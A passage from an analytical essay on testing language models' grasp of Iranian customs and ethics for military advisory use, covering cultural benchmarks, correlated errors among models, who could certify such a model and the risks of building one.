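The models did about as well as non-Iranian participants, and for similar reasons. They accepted offers at once and thanked people for compliments. One participant, told by an imaginary host "I won't take no for an answer", replied "Excuse me? I said no!" An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations.

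Much of the models' failure was specific to English. When the researchers put the scenarios in Persian, DeepSeek V3's score where taarof was expected rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English responses reflected.

Training also helped a small Llama 3 model, which initially scored 37.2% on the test scenarios that called for taarof. Twelve examples in the prompt raised this to 57.6%, fine-tuning on good answers to 59.0%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. But the training and test scenarios came from the same sources, and GPT-4 both helped write the training answers and marked the results. The gain shows that a model can learn this answer key, which native speakers themselves departed from almost one time in five.

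Sometimes the models behaved correctly for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner on the grounds that men customarily pay, although the rule of taarof in that scenario applies to both men and women. A test that scored only behavior would count this as a success, but the same model might fail to insist when a man offered to pay.

### Knowing a custom and applying it

*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tests knowledge of a custom separately from the ability to apply it. The researchers wrote 315 questions about Iranian customs and superstitions from their own experience of living in Iran. A factual question asks which fruit people put on the table on Yalda night, the longest night of the year (pomegranate). An applied question asks why a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon. She is following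 a traditional classification that counts melon as a "cold" food.

Seven models averaged 76.7% on the facts and 55.4% on the applied scenarios. The gap could mean they had memorised customs without understanding them. The applied questions may also just have been harder, and no Iranians took the test for comparison.

The remaining questions came in pairs. In one pair, the first version has everyone younger stand up when an elderly aunt enters the room, while the second has them greet her warmly but stay seated. The model has to classify each version as following tradition or not. A model that answers yes whenever a scene seems Persian will get the first right and the second wrong, and six of the seven models tended to do this. The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 with Dorna2, a version of it with further training on Persian text.

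| Task | Llama 3.1 | Dorna2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct behaviour | 63% | 91% |
| Rejecting violations | 73% | 30% |
| Cultural facts | 80% | 73% |
| Applied scenarios | 53% | 54% |

Accuracy across the pairs fell from 68% to about 60%, and the Persian training barely helped with the applied scenarios. Sakhaeirad and colleagues think the model learned to approve of customs because the training text mostly mentions them with approval. An officer who asked such a model whether her plan respected Iranian custom would probably hear that it did.

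These models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on questions that required short written answers in Persian. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both got about 86% of everyday facts right. On questions about short stories, GPT-5 scored 80% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66%. Both scored about 47% on Iranian social norms, but that test accepted only one answer to each question, so it probably marked some reasonable answers as wrong. Newer models may do better, but these larger models still scored lower on norms than on facts.

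### From etiquette to the ethics of war

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that a test of taarof covers too narrow a part of a culture. For a military system, a bigger problem is that taarof is so different from military decisions. Iranians practise taarof every day and learn it from other people's reactions, so almost any adult could mark the answers. Only a few dozen people decide how to respond to a blockade. They do so rarely and in secret, and they disagree with one another. Unlike taarof, the rules they follow can also be changed by an official decision. Araghchi, for example, could say that there was no longer a fatwa against nuclear weapons.

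A model that fails at taarof might still know the Shi'i law of siege, because jurists wrote that law down. *MELAC* (Aghababaloo and colleagues, 2025), the closest published test, is in Farsi and includes 300 questions on Iranian law by three legal scholars and 175 on religious rules, prepared with Shi'i, Sunni and Zoroastrian clergy. Good marks on it would show that a model knew the rules, but the Persian studies suggest that applying them is harder. For example, a model could recite al-Hilli's ban on poison and still fail to foresee that Iranians might compare a bombed desalination plant with Karbala.

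Learning about taarof, the Iranian system of etiquette, could make a military adviser's advice worse. An adviser who knew that a polite guest refuses twice might mistake Tehran's refusal of inspected food shipments for politeness and recommend sending the ships anyway.

A test for the ethics of war could use the paired questions. In one version, a commander who controls a river lets enemy soldiers drink. In the other, he denies them water until they surrender. Iranian clerics, officers, reformists and conscripts would judge both. The testers would keep the full distribution of answers instead of choosing one as correct, because a model that attributed the jurists' answer to every Iranian would be wrong about many of them.

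### Informants, partners and the other side's own model

Robinson's list of experts includes no Iranians. The simplest remedy is to add some to the design team, but it matters which ones. Heritage speakers are probably the people an American military project could most easily clear for secret work, and they scored roughly midway between natives and foreigners on taarof. With only eleven people in each group, the exact figure means little, but a team that hired heritage speakers should not assume they know what natives know. The team would also learn more by asking its informants to write questions the system will fail than by asking them to approve the system's answers.

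Rival states could also build part of a model together. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists jointly measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites so that both governments could trust the methods for verifying a treaty. Values can't be measured the way explosions can, and each government would try to influence how the model portrayed it. A joint model might therefore work best for official doctrine. Iranian officials could correct the American account of when Iran considers itself under attack, and American officials could do the same for Iran's account of the United States. Neither government would have to reveal what it would do under pressure.

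Using the other state's own language models as the source currently gives poor results for Iran. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested six Persian-adapted models, and the best scores were 59% on everyday facts, 39% on the stories and 21% on social norms. They attribute the low scores partly to the models' small size and machine-translated training text. Most of the six were also built on Meta's Llama. If an officer whose assistant ran on Defense Llama consulted Dorna for an Iranian view, both answers would come from models based on the same American one, so their agreement would be weak evidence about Iran.

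### Three assistants with one blind spot

Robinson's own remedy has the same weakness. He wanted two or three distinctly designed assistants within an organisation such as the Defense Department, so that a bias the designers shared would not escape notice. Suppose each of three assistants misses a particular bias about Iran 30% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss it is

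0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Now suppose they share a base model, which causes 20 of those 30 percentage points. In 20% of cases, the base model hides the bias from all three at once. In the other 80%, each assistant misses it independently with probability 0.125, which keeps its total at 30%. The probability that all three miss it is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.202, or about 20%.

The second and third assistants reduced the risk from 30% to 20%, rather than to below 3%. Adding seven more assistants on the same base would leave it at 20%.

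Assistants built on different base models can still make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from various companies. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with roughly 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. An officer with several assistants should therefore read any dissenting answer before accepting the majority's.

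*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they came from the same developer or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, so better assistants may be worse at catching one another's errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice, found that models leaned the same way even when they answered separately.

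Using different models helps to some extent. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models attempted practical calculation problems, and the correlations between their failures ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, well short of 1. Errors about Iran's values may be more correlated than errors in arithmetic, because the models learn about Iran from many of the same texts.

Robinson's plan would be stronger if the assistants drew on different evidence. One could use a language model, another rules written by Iranian jurists, and a third only the record of past decisions. They would still share any assumptions in the Defense Department's instructions.

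### Who may certify a model of Iran

Someone has to decide whether a model is good enough to use. An American intelligence agency would be judging its own country's picture of a rival. The Iranian government knows its doctrine better, but it censors other Iranians and has a stake in the result. If it thought the model would guide American threats, it would want the model to portray Iran as never giving way. Exile organisations can speak more freely but also have a stake. Some want Washington to believe that the Iranian government is too fanatical to deter, or too weak to survive.

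Existing tests reflect who wrote them and where. Farsi and colleagues worked mostly at Iranian institutions, including Part, the company that makes Dorna. Their religious questions cover Islam and Zoroastrianism but not the Baha'i faith, which Iran does not recognise. The questions also leave out Christianity and Judaism, which Iran does recognise, so censorship may not be the reason. Sakhaeirad and colleagues, who work in Switzerland, Iran and Britain, acknowledge that their questions reflect their own view of the standard form of each custom.

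No single body has the standing to certify "Iran's values", because different people are competent to check different claims. Government jurists can say whether the model states official doctrine correctly, even if they lie about whether the leadership follows it. Former officials can judge the model's account of how the security council argues, up to the date they left. A villager can object when the model describes villagers wrongly, though she is no authority on the security council. An engineer in Virginia has no better information that would justify overruling her. The certificate should specify which claims each group checked and when.

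Agreement between political opponents should count as stronger evidence for the model's account than agreement between allies. If a government cleric and an exiled lawyer both accept its account of who may authorise a concession, they are unlikely to have made the same error for the same political reason. They might still share the outlook of educated Persian speakers and miss what Kurds or Baluchis would say. Where opponents disagree, the model should report both accounts with their sources, and a planner should prefer a course of action that is tolerable under either account.

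### Whether to build an accurate model at all

Some of the Iranians whose help the project needs would refuse, with good reason. An air force can use a system that models what people hold sacred to avoid certain sites, or to find the ones whose loss would hurt most. Robinson himself wanted comparisons of ethical frameworks to help choose targets. Such a system can also write propaganda in a convincing local voice. Sadr and colleagues warn that their methods could help deceptive systems "manipulate through cultural mimicry". *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examines how faithfully models small enough to run locally can keep up a political persona.

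Supporters can reply that states also kill people because they misunderstand each other, as in Robinson's invented disaster. A real misunderstanding arose over Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials seem to have feared that it was cover for a real attack. Historians dispute how close the two sides came to war, but Ronald Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders genuinely feared the United States. An accurate model of those leaders would have included that fear, and an American planner who consulted it might have changed the exercise.

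The reply is strongest for crises, where a government may get only one chance to interpret a move correctly. Propagandists depend less on an accurate model because they can easily try many messages and keep whatever works. Accuracy probably helps crisis management more than it helps propaganda, but not more than it helps coercion. For example, a planner who learned in 1983 that the Soviet leaders were frightened could have cancelled part of the exercise to calm them, or enlarged it to frighten them further.

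The model can't control which of these its owner does. Robinson's assistant would compare either plan with American values, but it would use the weights the strategist gave it. An Iranian asked to correct the system would therefore want to know who could use it and for what, and whether anyone outside the American chain of command could check. A military project would struggle to give those assurances. Without them, it would probably have to rely on the informants who care least what happens to the people they describe.
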